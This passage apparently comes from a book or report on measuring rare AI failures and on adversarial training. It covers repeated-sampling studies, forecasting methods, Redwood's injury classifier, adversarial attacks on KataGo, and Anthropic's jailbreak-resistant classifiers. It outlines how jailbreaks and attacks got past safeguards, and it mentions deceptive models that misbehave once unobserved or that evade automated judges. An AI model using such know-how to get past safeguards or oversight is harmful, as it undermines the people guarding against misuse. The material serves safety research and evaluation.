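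Testers can run thousands of copies of an AI model quickly and cheaply, which is a large advantage over testing aircraft. Suppose a chatbot's answer costs a tenth of a cent to generate and grade. Three million answers then cost $3,000, and 3 billion cost $3 million, which a large company can afford. For an agent whose tasks cost $10 each, the same tests cost $30 million and $30 billion. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they acknowledged that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts were then whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that judged the results could be trusted, and both apply to language models.

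### The same question 10,000 times

A language model's failures can be rare because few prompts cause them, or because a prompt causes them in only a small share of the model's answers. Safety benchmarks usually include many prompts but take only one or a few answers to each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, and took 10,000 answers to each. They used no jailbreaks. For comparison, they also took one answer to each question under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

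| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of questions | 99.5% of questions |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B could produce these results even if it rarely gives harmful answers. If it gives one in every 5,000 tries on average, there is an 86% chance of seeing at least one in 10,000 tries, but someone who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal. The rare answers matter to a company that handles billions of queries and to an attacker who can keep asking.

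An automated judge graded the answers, and its mistakes accumulate just as the model's do. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of the questions. The Olmo result suggests a lower error rate, because even if every flag there was a mistake and the mistakes were spread evenly, the judge wrongly flagged only about one answer in 50,000. But other models' answers may have been harder to grade.

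Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared sampling 5 answers per prompt with sampling 150, using 5,694 prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe answers 7.50% of the time with 5 answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts on which it failed at least once doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the average rate stayed at 0.63% while the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 84 to 290. Five answers per prompt were enough to measure average-case reliability, but they missed at least half of the prompts that could produce a failure.

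Judge errors could explain much of the increase for Qwen. One of the researchers checked 200 responses and agreed with the automated judge on only 80% of them. If the judge wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in a thousand, about 14% of prompts that never produce a harmful answer would appear to fail within 150 tries. Qwen failed in the deep test on 16% of the prompts it had passed in the shallow one. Gemma's figure was 3.8%, so fewer of its failures could be false alarms of this kind.

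Testers who can't collect 150 answers to every prompt can choose which prompts to test further. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a predictor on results from five answers per prompt and used it to rank the prompts that hadn't yet failed. Testing the top tenth found 25.4% of Qwen's remaining failures, compared with the 10% expected from a random tenth. Choosing the prompts most similar to known failures found almost as many.

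Models still fail when the randomness in their answers is turned off. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature zero, the least random setting, and 7.6% at temperature one. The small difference suggests that much of the average failure rate comes from prompts on which a model fails most of the time. Sampling many answers per prompt is more useful for prompts on which the model usually behaves well.

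### Forecasting a larger deployment

Even 10,000 answers per prompt won't reveal what happens on prompts outside the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict this from the prompts that came closest to causing a failure. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's answer shows a given bad behaviour. Two queries may both get a refusal even if this probability is one in a thousand for the first and one in a billion for the second, so a tester who records only refusals would miss the difference.

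To forecast the worst query among n queries in deployment, they:

1. sample a much smaller number of queries, such as 1,000, from the same distribution
2. estimate the elicitation probability p of each query
3. convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p
4. take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high
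5. extend the line until that share is 1/n, and convert the score there back to a probability.

If a and b are the constants of the fitted line, the forecast score satisfies

ln(1/n) = aψ + b.

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the line approximately straight.

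Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million, the highest is one in 10,000, and the points between them lie on the line. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries then cuts −ln p by a third:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
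| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |

A developer who had seen no query with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer could expect one of 100,000 users to send a query with about a one-in-60 chance.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude that would write such requests generated 100,000 queries for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests, they measured how likely the model was to produce one fixed harmful sentence, because the probability of an exact sentence takes little compute to calculate.

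The forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasting too high is the safer error. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than one order of magnitude must have missed by at least 3.5 on average, or a factor of about 3,000. A developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be this far off. The share within one order of magnitude was higher in larger tests, reaching 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000.

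A model can give harmful instructions in many ways besides one fixed sentence, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key word for the substance. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the quantities being estimated were larger and easier to measure.

They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. On questions where no prompt in the small test had pushed the probability above 50%, the forecasts missed by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. This advantage is much smaller, and developers would most need a forecast in these cases.

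The tests extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect it to continue to much larger deployments, but going from a thousand queries to a billion means extending it by six orders of magnitude.

### Sampling from an unsafe version

The forecasts need elicitation probabilities, which are expensive to measure when they are small. Angell and colleagues made this cheaper with importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. The tester samples from a different model that fails often, then corrects for the difference. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version gives it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then

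P(harm) = the average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over answers from the unsafe version.

Suppose the original gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the unsafe version does so half the time. In the simplest case, every harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely from the original. A tester who takes 500 answers from the unsafe version gets about 250 harmful ones. Each counts as 1/5,000, so the estimate is

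(250 × 1/5,000) / 500 = 0.0001,

which is correct. If the tester took the 500 answers from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers at all.

Angell and colleagues made the unsafe version with activation steering, which requires no retraining. They recorded the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, subtracted one average from the other, and added a multiple of the difference back into the network while it was answering. Harmful answers stay rare if the steering is too weak, but if it is too strong, the model gives harmful answers that the original would almost never give, which are poor evidence about the original. So they also blended the steered model's probabilities with the original's, and used only the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings on a tenth of the questions and applied them to all the questions.

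The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked when the misbehaviour was flattering the user or making things up in response to innocent questions.

In real models the ratio p(x)/q(x) varies greatly between answers, so the method is less reliable than the example suggests. The formula is correct on average for any unsafe version that can produce all the original's harmful answers. But suppose half of the original's harmful answers are of a kind that the unsafe version gives only once in 100,000 tries. A tester who takes 500 samples will almost certainly miss that kind and report half the true risk, with no sign of the error. If an answer of that kind does turn up, its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high.

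Ordinary sampling can check the estimates only where failures are common enough to appear. Angell and colleagues checked theirs with 10,000 ordinary samples per question and left out questions where no failure appeared. Some of their other estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, and nobody has confirmed that these are even roughly right. Later work has the same difficulty. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compared its method with that of Angell and colleagues using 14,336 samples from a small story-writing model, and needed more than a million ordinary samples for a reference value.

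These failures are even harder to estimate for agents, because an agent's run has many steps and the run's correction weight is the product of the ratios at every step. If the ratio at each of 20 steps can vary by a factor of two, the weight can vary by a factor of about a million, so a few runs may determine the estimate. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations with a simulated user but haven't tested the extension.

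Testers can instead guide the search step by step, continuing runs that seem to be heading for failure and dropping the rest. This requires a score for how close an unfinished run is to failing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that the ideal score is the probability of failure from that point on. At the start of a run, this is the number the tester is trying to find. The paper therefore defines failure separately from the score that guides the search, so that a rough score doesn't change what counts as a failure.

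### Learning from weaker agents

Testers were looking for rare failures in trained agents before language models became the main concern. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid on its feet. A typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who chose starting positions at random would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the agent was trained on.

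A predictor of dangerous starting positions would help, but training one requires many examples of failure. Uesato and colleagues got them from earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often during training. They drew a batch of starting positions, ran the finished agent from the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed. The median number of episodes needed to find a failure dropped from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid, and from 1,000 to 5 for the car.

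Finding a failure doesn't show how common it is. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues used the predictor to choose dangerous positions more often and then reweighted the results, as in importance sampling. This method took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate with 95% reliability. That 34-fold saving is smaller than the saving of about 3,100-fold for finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to cover all the ways of failing, while a search can stop at the first failure.

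The estimates also helped them choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never fell during ordinary testing, so it couldn't rank them. The guided method picked one that was more than three times as reliable.

The method mainly assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. This was reasonable for a humanoid losing its balance, but it is less so for a highly capable agent, whose most dangerous failures may require skills that earlier versions lacked. For example, Anthropic tried eight production models on a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack and none carried it out, so a predictor trained on their records would have had few examples to learn from.

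### Estimating without finding an example

Importance sampling and guided search both rely on finding failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) explains why this may not always be possible. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. We can estimate the probability of any chosen code as one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random, even though finding an input that produces it is infeasible. A search might similarly fail to find a well-hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model.

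Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words, and tried to estimate how often each of 256 chosen tokens would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities, which they found by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost never have produced the chosen token.

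Two methods search for inputs that make a chosen token more likely, then reweight them. An alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, needs no example of the rare output. It runs the model on random inputs, records the internal activity just before the output, and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of those that would produce the token.

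They scored each estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the score penalises false reassurance more heavily.

The search methods did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. A simple bell-curve method was barely better than always guessing the same number. Searching was therefore the better choice wherever it could succeed, but the SHA-256 example remains a theoretical reason to develop methods that don't search. Wu and Hilton think such methods could also offer a new way to train models to fail less often. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with another method based on internal activity, again for single tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

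A single token is far simpler than the failures people worry about. A developer worried about one particular token could just block it. Wu and Hilton note that the behaviour can be anything a program can check, including whether another model finds bugs in a piece of code, but they didn't test such cases. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts methods from statistical physics, says the field is still in its infancy.

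### Who chooses the inputs

All these estimates depend on a set or distribution of inputs that somebody chose. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability in one environment doesn't predict its reliability in another. Language models can be extremely sensitive to small changes in wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to elicit harmful answers. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous rewording.

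A tester can partly deal with this by sampling many rewordings. Angell and colleagues took 30% of the resulting 7,725 questions and used the estimates for those questions to predict the chance that a group of the remaining ones would include a question above a given level of risk. The predictions were accurate, but both groups were random samples from the same collection, and real users don't draw their questions from a collection the tester has already seen.

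Unforeseen situations are harder to deal with than unforeseen wordings. Sampling 10,000 answers to every existing test prompt wouldn't have revealed the failures in Anthropic's 2026 incidents, because no test included the situation that led to them. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives every possible input some probability, mainly to catch a model that behaves well only when it believes it is being tested. The estimated probability would then be extremely small, and the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident.

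Steering a model, as Angell and colleagues do, requires access to its weights, the numbers that define the network. The developer has these, but outside testers and regulators often don't. They can still sample answers repeatedly, which takes more computation, and use the results in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

The judge's errors affect estimates by both insiders and outsiders. For very rare failures, its false alarms matter more than its misses. A judge that misses a quarter of real failures makes the estimate a quarter too low, which hardly matters when the uncertainty is a factor of ten. But if the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, about 99% of its flags are false. People can remove these false alarms by checking the flagged answers by hand, but they can't check the millions of unflagged answers for misses.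 Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might produce harmful behaviour that the judge doesn't recognise. The miss rate would then no longer stay at a quarter, and the estimate could be wrong by any amount.

An adaptive attacker undermines the forecasts most directly, because the attacker doesn't draw queries from the tester's distribution. Jones and colleagues restrict their claims to attackers who don't adapt. In the example above, the worst of 10,000 ordinary queries had an elicitation probability of 0.2%. An attacker who finds that query can send it 1,500 times for a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer, or keep rewording it until the elicitation probability is much higher. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers also measure elicitation probabilities on live traffic and watch the highest, which could give some warning as attackers' queries improve.

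## What training against worst-case inputs has achieved

In adversarial training, developers find inputs that make a model fail and train the model on them. This usually protects the model against the attacks used in training, but new attackers have nearly always found a way around it. Attackers still get past the best recent safeguards for language models, though finding a successful attack takes much longer.

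### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce its average loss on a set of examples. Adversarial training first replaces each example x with the worst input x′ in a set S(x) around it, such as every image within a small distance per pixel. If y is the right answer, the objective is to choose the θ that minimises

the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

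Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that finding the exact worst-case input (the inner maximum) is intractable (NP-hard) in most practical cases. Developers therefore run an attack that finds a bad input, which may not be the worst one.

Suppose a toy classifier recognises cats from two measurements, a clear outline x₁ and a faint texture x₂. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it gives "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The weights are 1 and 10. One picture of a cat measures 1 and 0.2, so its score is 3 and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 95%. An attacker may shift each measurement by up to 0.3. One round of adversarial training then has three steps:

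1. The attack lowers both measurements as far as it can, to 0.7 and −0.1. The score drops to −0.3 and the probability of "cat" to 43%, so the classifier gets the picture wrong.
2. Training adds (1 − 0.43) times each altered measurement to its weight. The weights become 1.40 and 9.94, and the probability of "cat" for the altered picture rises to almost 50%.
3. The attack starts again on the updated classifier, because a different alteration may now be the worst.

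Ordinary training on the unaltered picture would have raised both weights. Adversarial training lowers the weight on texture because the attacker can change that measurement enough to make it indicate the wrong class. If other pictures are similar, the classifier eventually stops using texture.

This is one reason adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy. If a classifier can identify 95% of pictures from outline and texture together but only 85% from outline alone, the robust classifier loses ten percentage points of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Hendrycks and Woodside called the loss of accuracy in real image models dramatic.

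The objective is also an average of the worst-case losses on individual pictures. A model can do well on it and still fail completely on one picture in a thousand, or on an input outside every S(x). Adversarial training therefore doesn't directly minimise the maximum loss, even when the attack in the inner step is perfect.

### Why image defences stalled

Researchers have tried hardest with images. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini estimated that they had written almost 10,000 papers on the problem in ten years. He showed that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, seemed to be improving roughly linearly when researchers introduced a standard test called AutoAttack in 2020. The trend pointed to about 90% accuracy by the time of the talk, but the results levelled off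 over the next four years. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a paper by Rando, Zhang, Carlini and others, still describes resistance to small pixel changes as largely unsolved.

Many of the defences never worked. Carlini showed this for one from a leading security conference. The classifier had 92% accuracy on ordinary images, and its designers' own attack seemed to raise this to 100%, a sign that the test was faulty, since an attack should not make a model more accurate. Carlini changed one character in the evaluation code, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%. According to Schwinn and colleagues, later tests showed that most of the defences without mathematical proofs were flawed, often using standard attacks that already existed when the defences were published.

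Carlini found this record especially worrying because image defences are the easiest to check. The same calculation that trains an image classifier can also be used to attack it, so a tester can search for its failures automatically. No such method exists for finding every bug in an ordinary computer program. Carlini acknowledged that the field may have chosen too hard a problem, since it usually assumes an attacker who can inspect the whole network and alter any pixel.

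### The injury classifier

Redwood Research tried adversarial training on text and aimed for much higher reliability than typical academic work, with as many nines as it could get. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that a typical academic result for CIFAR-10 might be 50% accuracy under attack, which is about a third of a nine.

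Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a system that reads three sentences of a fan-fiction story and adds a fourth. The new sentence must not introduce any physical injury, which the researchers used as a stand-in for a catastrophe. One language model generates sentences, and a classifier about a ninth of its size estimates the probability that each contains an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another.

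They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, a tenth of which contained injuries. They then attacked it in three ways and trained it on the results:

- Contractors wrote passages by hand while watching the classifier's score, and submitted those that they considered injurious but that scored below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the successful passages, and people checked the paraphrases that got past the classifier. This produced 12,514 examples.
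- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the score and suggested replacements. This produced 4,904 examples.

Each time the researchers added adversarial examples, they removed the same number of ordinary ones, so any improvement would come from better data rather than more data.

For the final tests, Ziegler and colleagues lowered the threshold from the 5% used during the attacks to about 0.2%, the lowest they found that didn't noticeably spoil the stories. The system rejected any sentence whose estimated probability of injury was above that. The final classifier wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, yet raters preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Rejecting so many harmless passages does little damage when the system can propose another sentence,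 but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would soon lose its users.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed. It made no measurable difference to the failure rate on ordinary stories.

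### Why two misses in 100,000 proved so little

In the random test of 100,033 passages, the filter cut the number of injuries that got through from 2,447 to two, a reduction of more than a thousandfold. But the classifier achieved this before any adversarial training, so the reduction came mainly from ordinary training and the strict threshold. Two misses in 2,447 are also too few to compare classifiers, because the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%.

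Even a precise estimate of that rate would have revealed little about the worst case. Redwood estimated that finding one of the original classifier's failures by randomly sampling ordinary stories would require labelling about 30,000 passages, at a cost of around $10,000. A contractor searching for failures with the tool could find one in 13 minutes, for about $8.

Ziegler told Filan that the two kinds of test loosely correspond to two ways a deceptive AI system might misbehave. The system might wait for a clear sign that it was no longer in training, and testers can try to imitate that sign with an attack. Or it might misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably pass testing but fail at some point in a much larger deployment. A good result on one kind of test doesn't rule out the other kind of misbehaviour.

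In the same interview, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team later concluded that it had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. After the paper's publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The final classifier gave this passage a 0.1% probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass.

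The team also found that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. At a threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of a separate set of tool-assisted passages as harmless, although most contained injuries. There were several possible reasons. The classifier was small, and most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases. The team had updated the classifier only once during the last round, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. Some of the measured gain may also have come from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks, without getting better at recognising injuries.

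These are mostly problems with one project's execution, and the team didn't think it had shown that adversarial training can't work. The experiment also mainly tested what Christiano would call benign failures, since a classifier that doesn't understand a passage will miss the injury in it. A larger model would have fewer of these failures, but not necessarily fewer malign ones. The team wanted its next tasks to be ones where only a competent model could cause a catastrophe.

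### Defending a superhuman Go program

Robustness should be much easier to achieve in Go. The rules limit what an attacker can do, winning and losing are clearly defined, and KataGo, the Go program discussed earlier, is far better than any human. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, add that playing Go well does not basically conflict with resisting attack, whereas image classifiers may have to trade accuracy for robustness.

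In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) began with an attacking program that caused KataGo to end the game too early. They blocked this with a hand-written rule, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the protected program, and it found a different weakness. KataGo builds a large ring of stones and does not detect that the ring is about to be captured. For most of each game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, sometimes until one move before the capture.

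The attacker described earlier won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo but loses to amateurs, so it hasn't found a better way to play Go in general.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker was winning none of its 50 test games against a version that examined just 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then increased the attacker's training by about half. It won 47% of games against the same version of KataGo when that version examined 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% when that version examined 100,000.

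Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continuing programme of training on dangerous positions. The second was a contest of nine rounds, in which they trained a defender against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved defender. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. In each case they trained a new attacker against the result:

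| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers mostly used variations on the ring of stones. People find these variations about equally easy to deal with, but the defended programs had learned to handle particular versions of the trick rather than the idea behind it. Training against one kind of attack also left the programs vulnerable to other kinds. A separate attacker, using a trick that didn't involve a ring, beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 positions per move. Training this attacker took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

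The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from FAR.AI, the research group behind the Go studies, reports that the 65% win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. After the nine rounds, an attacker with no access to the earlier rounds won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions but only 4% when it examined 4,096. This attacker had used less than 5% of the defender's computing power, so one that used more might win more often. The final attacker from the contest did win more often.

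Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so faster ways of finding varied attacks might help the defender considerably. Wang and colleagues also thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make attacks on KataGo require too much computing power to be practical. Nobody has yet done this, even in Go, where failure is clearly defined and an opponent can only place stones.

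### Anthropic's classifiers

The most successful safeguards for language models use the same basic design as Redwood's experiment. They leave the main model alone and train separate classifiers to block bad answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first version. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed, such as explaining school chemistry, and what isn't, such as helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. Language models use the list to write training examples of both kinds, and an automated process adds new attacks based on known ones. One classifier checks what the user writes, and another checks the answer as it appears and can stop it partway.

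Anthropic aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, rather than every harmful answer. It chose this goal because someone without expertise would need many detailed and reliable answers to build a weapon. This goal is easier than Redwood's, where a single description of an injury counted as a catastrophe.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten dangerous questions, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. An attacker can exploit a programming error as easily as a weakness in the classifier, and one apparent success came from an error that let part of an answer through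 after the classifier had flagged it.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version. With it, the model refused more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. It increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. But the thousands of hours of human attacks targeted the stricter prototype, so they are weak evidence about the practical version, and the 95% figure is an average over a fixed set of attacks.

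*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people later found four universal jailbreaks in a system of the same design, taking an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates. The attackers exploited the fact that the system judged questions and answers separately. Anthropic therefore built an "exchange" classifier, which judges each answer together with the question that prompted it.

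The exchange classifier took a lot of compute to run, so the next version screened all traffic with a less compute-intensive classifier and passed only about a tenth of it to a stronger one. The production version's initial check takes even less compute because it uses a linear probe, a weighted sum of signals that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. This version sends about 5.5% of traffic for further checking.

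| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost relative to the older system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the production version. They found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions.

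The clearest achievement is the fall in cost. If the older system still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the production version would add less than 1%. Refusals of ordinary requests have fallen from 0.38% to 0.05%, but most of that drop came before the newer designs, since the older system in the table refused only 0.073%.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce 3.7 high-risk attacks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers learn from their failures. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some tests. Participants in the bounty programme found no attack that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated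 tools.

A successful attack may still make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. This loss of accuracy helps the defender, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

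These results are also relevant to whether companies would do such work anyway. Anthropic developed the first version to meet its own published safety commitments, and the UK and US governments' testing institutes and FAR.AI helped attack later versions. Commercial pressure probably did less to start the project than to reduce the refusals and computing costs, which customers notice.

### How much effort an attack takes

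Even if every defence eventually fails, testers can compare how long each one lasts. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, described earlier, defences lasted from ten minutes to more than seven hours.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak through random search. It found uneven safeguards across companies. When the search finds nothing, the leaderboard reports a statistical lower bound on the cost. For example, if 1,000 attempts at $5 each all fail, the rule of three from the last section puts the success rate below about 0.3%, so a success should cost at least about $1,700 on average. That bound applies only to random search. FAR.AI also had experts guide the search, and an expert may find a jailbreak for much less.

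The effort needed to break a defence also depends on what the attacker knows. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of adversarial training for AI agents, notes that an "adaptive" attacker in machine learning usually means one who knows how the defence works, while in computer security it means one who keeps trying and learns from the responses. A defence can withstand persistent attackers who don't know its design but fail quickly against one who does.

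Sharma and colleagues kept some details of their classifiers secret for security reasons. This is sensible for a company protecting a product, but it makes the measured hours harder to interpret. If part of the protection comes from secrecy, a leak could suddenly reduce the effort an attack takes. Schwinn and colleagues cite an old principle of cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Hours of human work will also become a poorer measure as attackers use AI agents for more of the search.

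### Is the problem easier for language models?

Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work on attacks and defences may produce little meaningful progress, because language models have made the problem harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but people disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. For image classifiers, the set S was every image within a small distance of the original, while for a chatbot it is usually any text at all. Automated attacks on text are weaker than those on images, and people still find failures that the automated attacks miss.

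Weak attacks make a model look safer than it is, and researchers can seldom prove a useful limit on how badly a language model can fail (the next section explains why). Schwinn and colleagues note that an attacker with no limits should always beat an image classifier, so a test in which such an attacker fails must be faulty. This check no longer works well for language models because automated attacks can fail even against models with no defences, which makes a failed attack much harder to interpret.

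Automated judging can also make a defence look more robust than it is. Researchers often use another language model to decide whether an answer is harmful, and an attack may fool both the defence and the judge. Rando and colleagues give an extreme example in which the defence uses the same model as the judge and blocks whatever it rates as harmful. This defence would get a perfect score however many dangerous answers the model missed. They also report that the original tests of several language-model defences overestimated their robustness, much as happened with images.

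Others think language models should be easier to protect. Sharma and colleagues call defence against universal jailbreaks tractable, and some researchers who had seen very slow progress on images have become more optimistic about text. One argument, which Rando and colleagues report without endorsing, is that a safeguard only has to prevent certain behaviour, whatever the context. For example, a language model can refuse every request to explain how to make a nerve agent. An image classifier can't just stop using the label "guacamole", because it still has to apply it to pictures that do show guacamole.

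The argument works best for subjects that hardly anyone needs help with. It is weaker for hacking, where the same request might come from a criminal or from someone testing their own company's security, and the right answer depends on who is asking.

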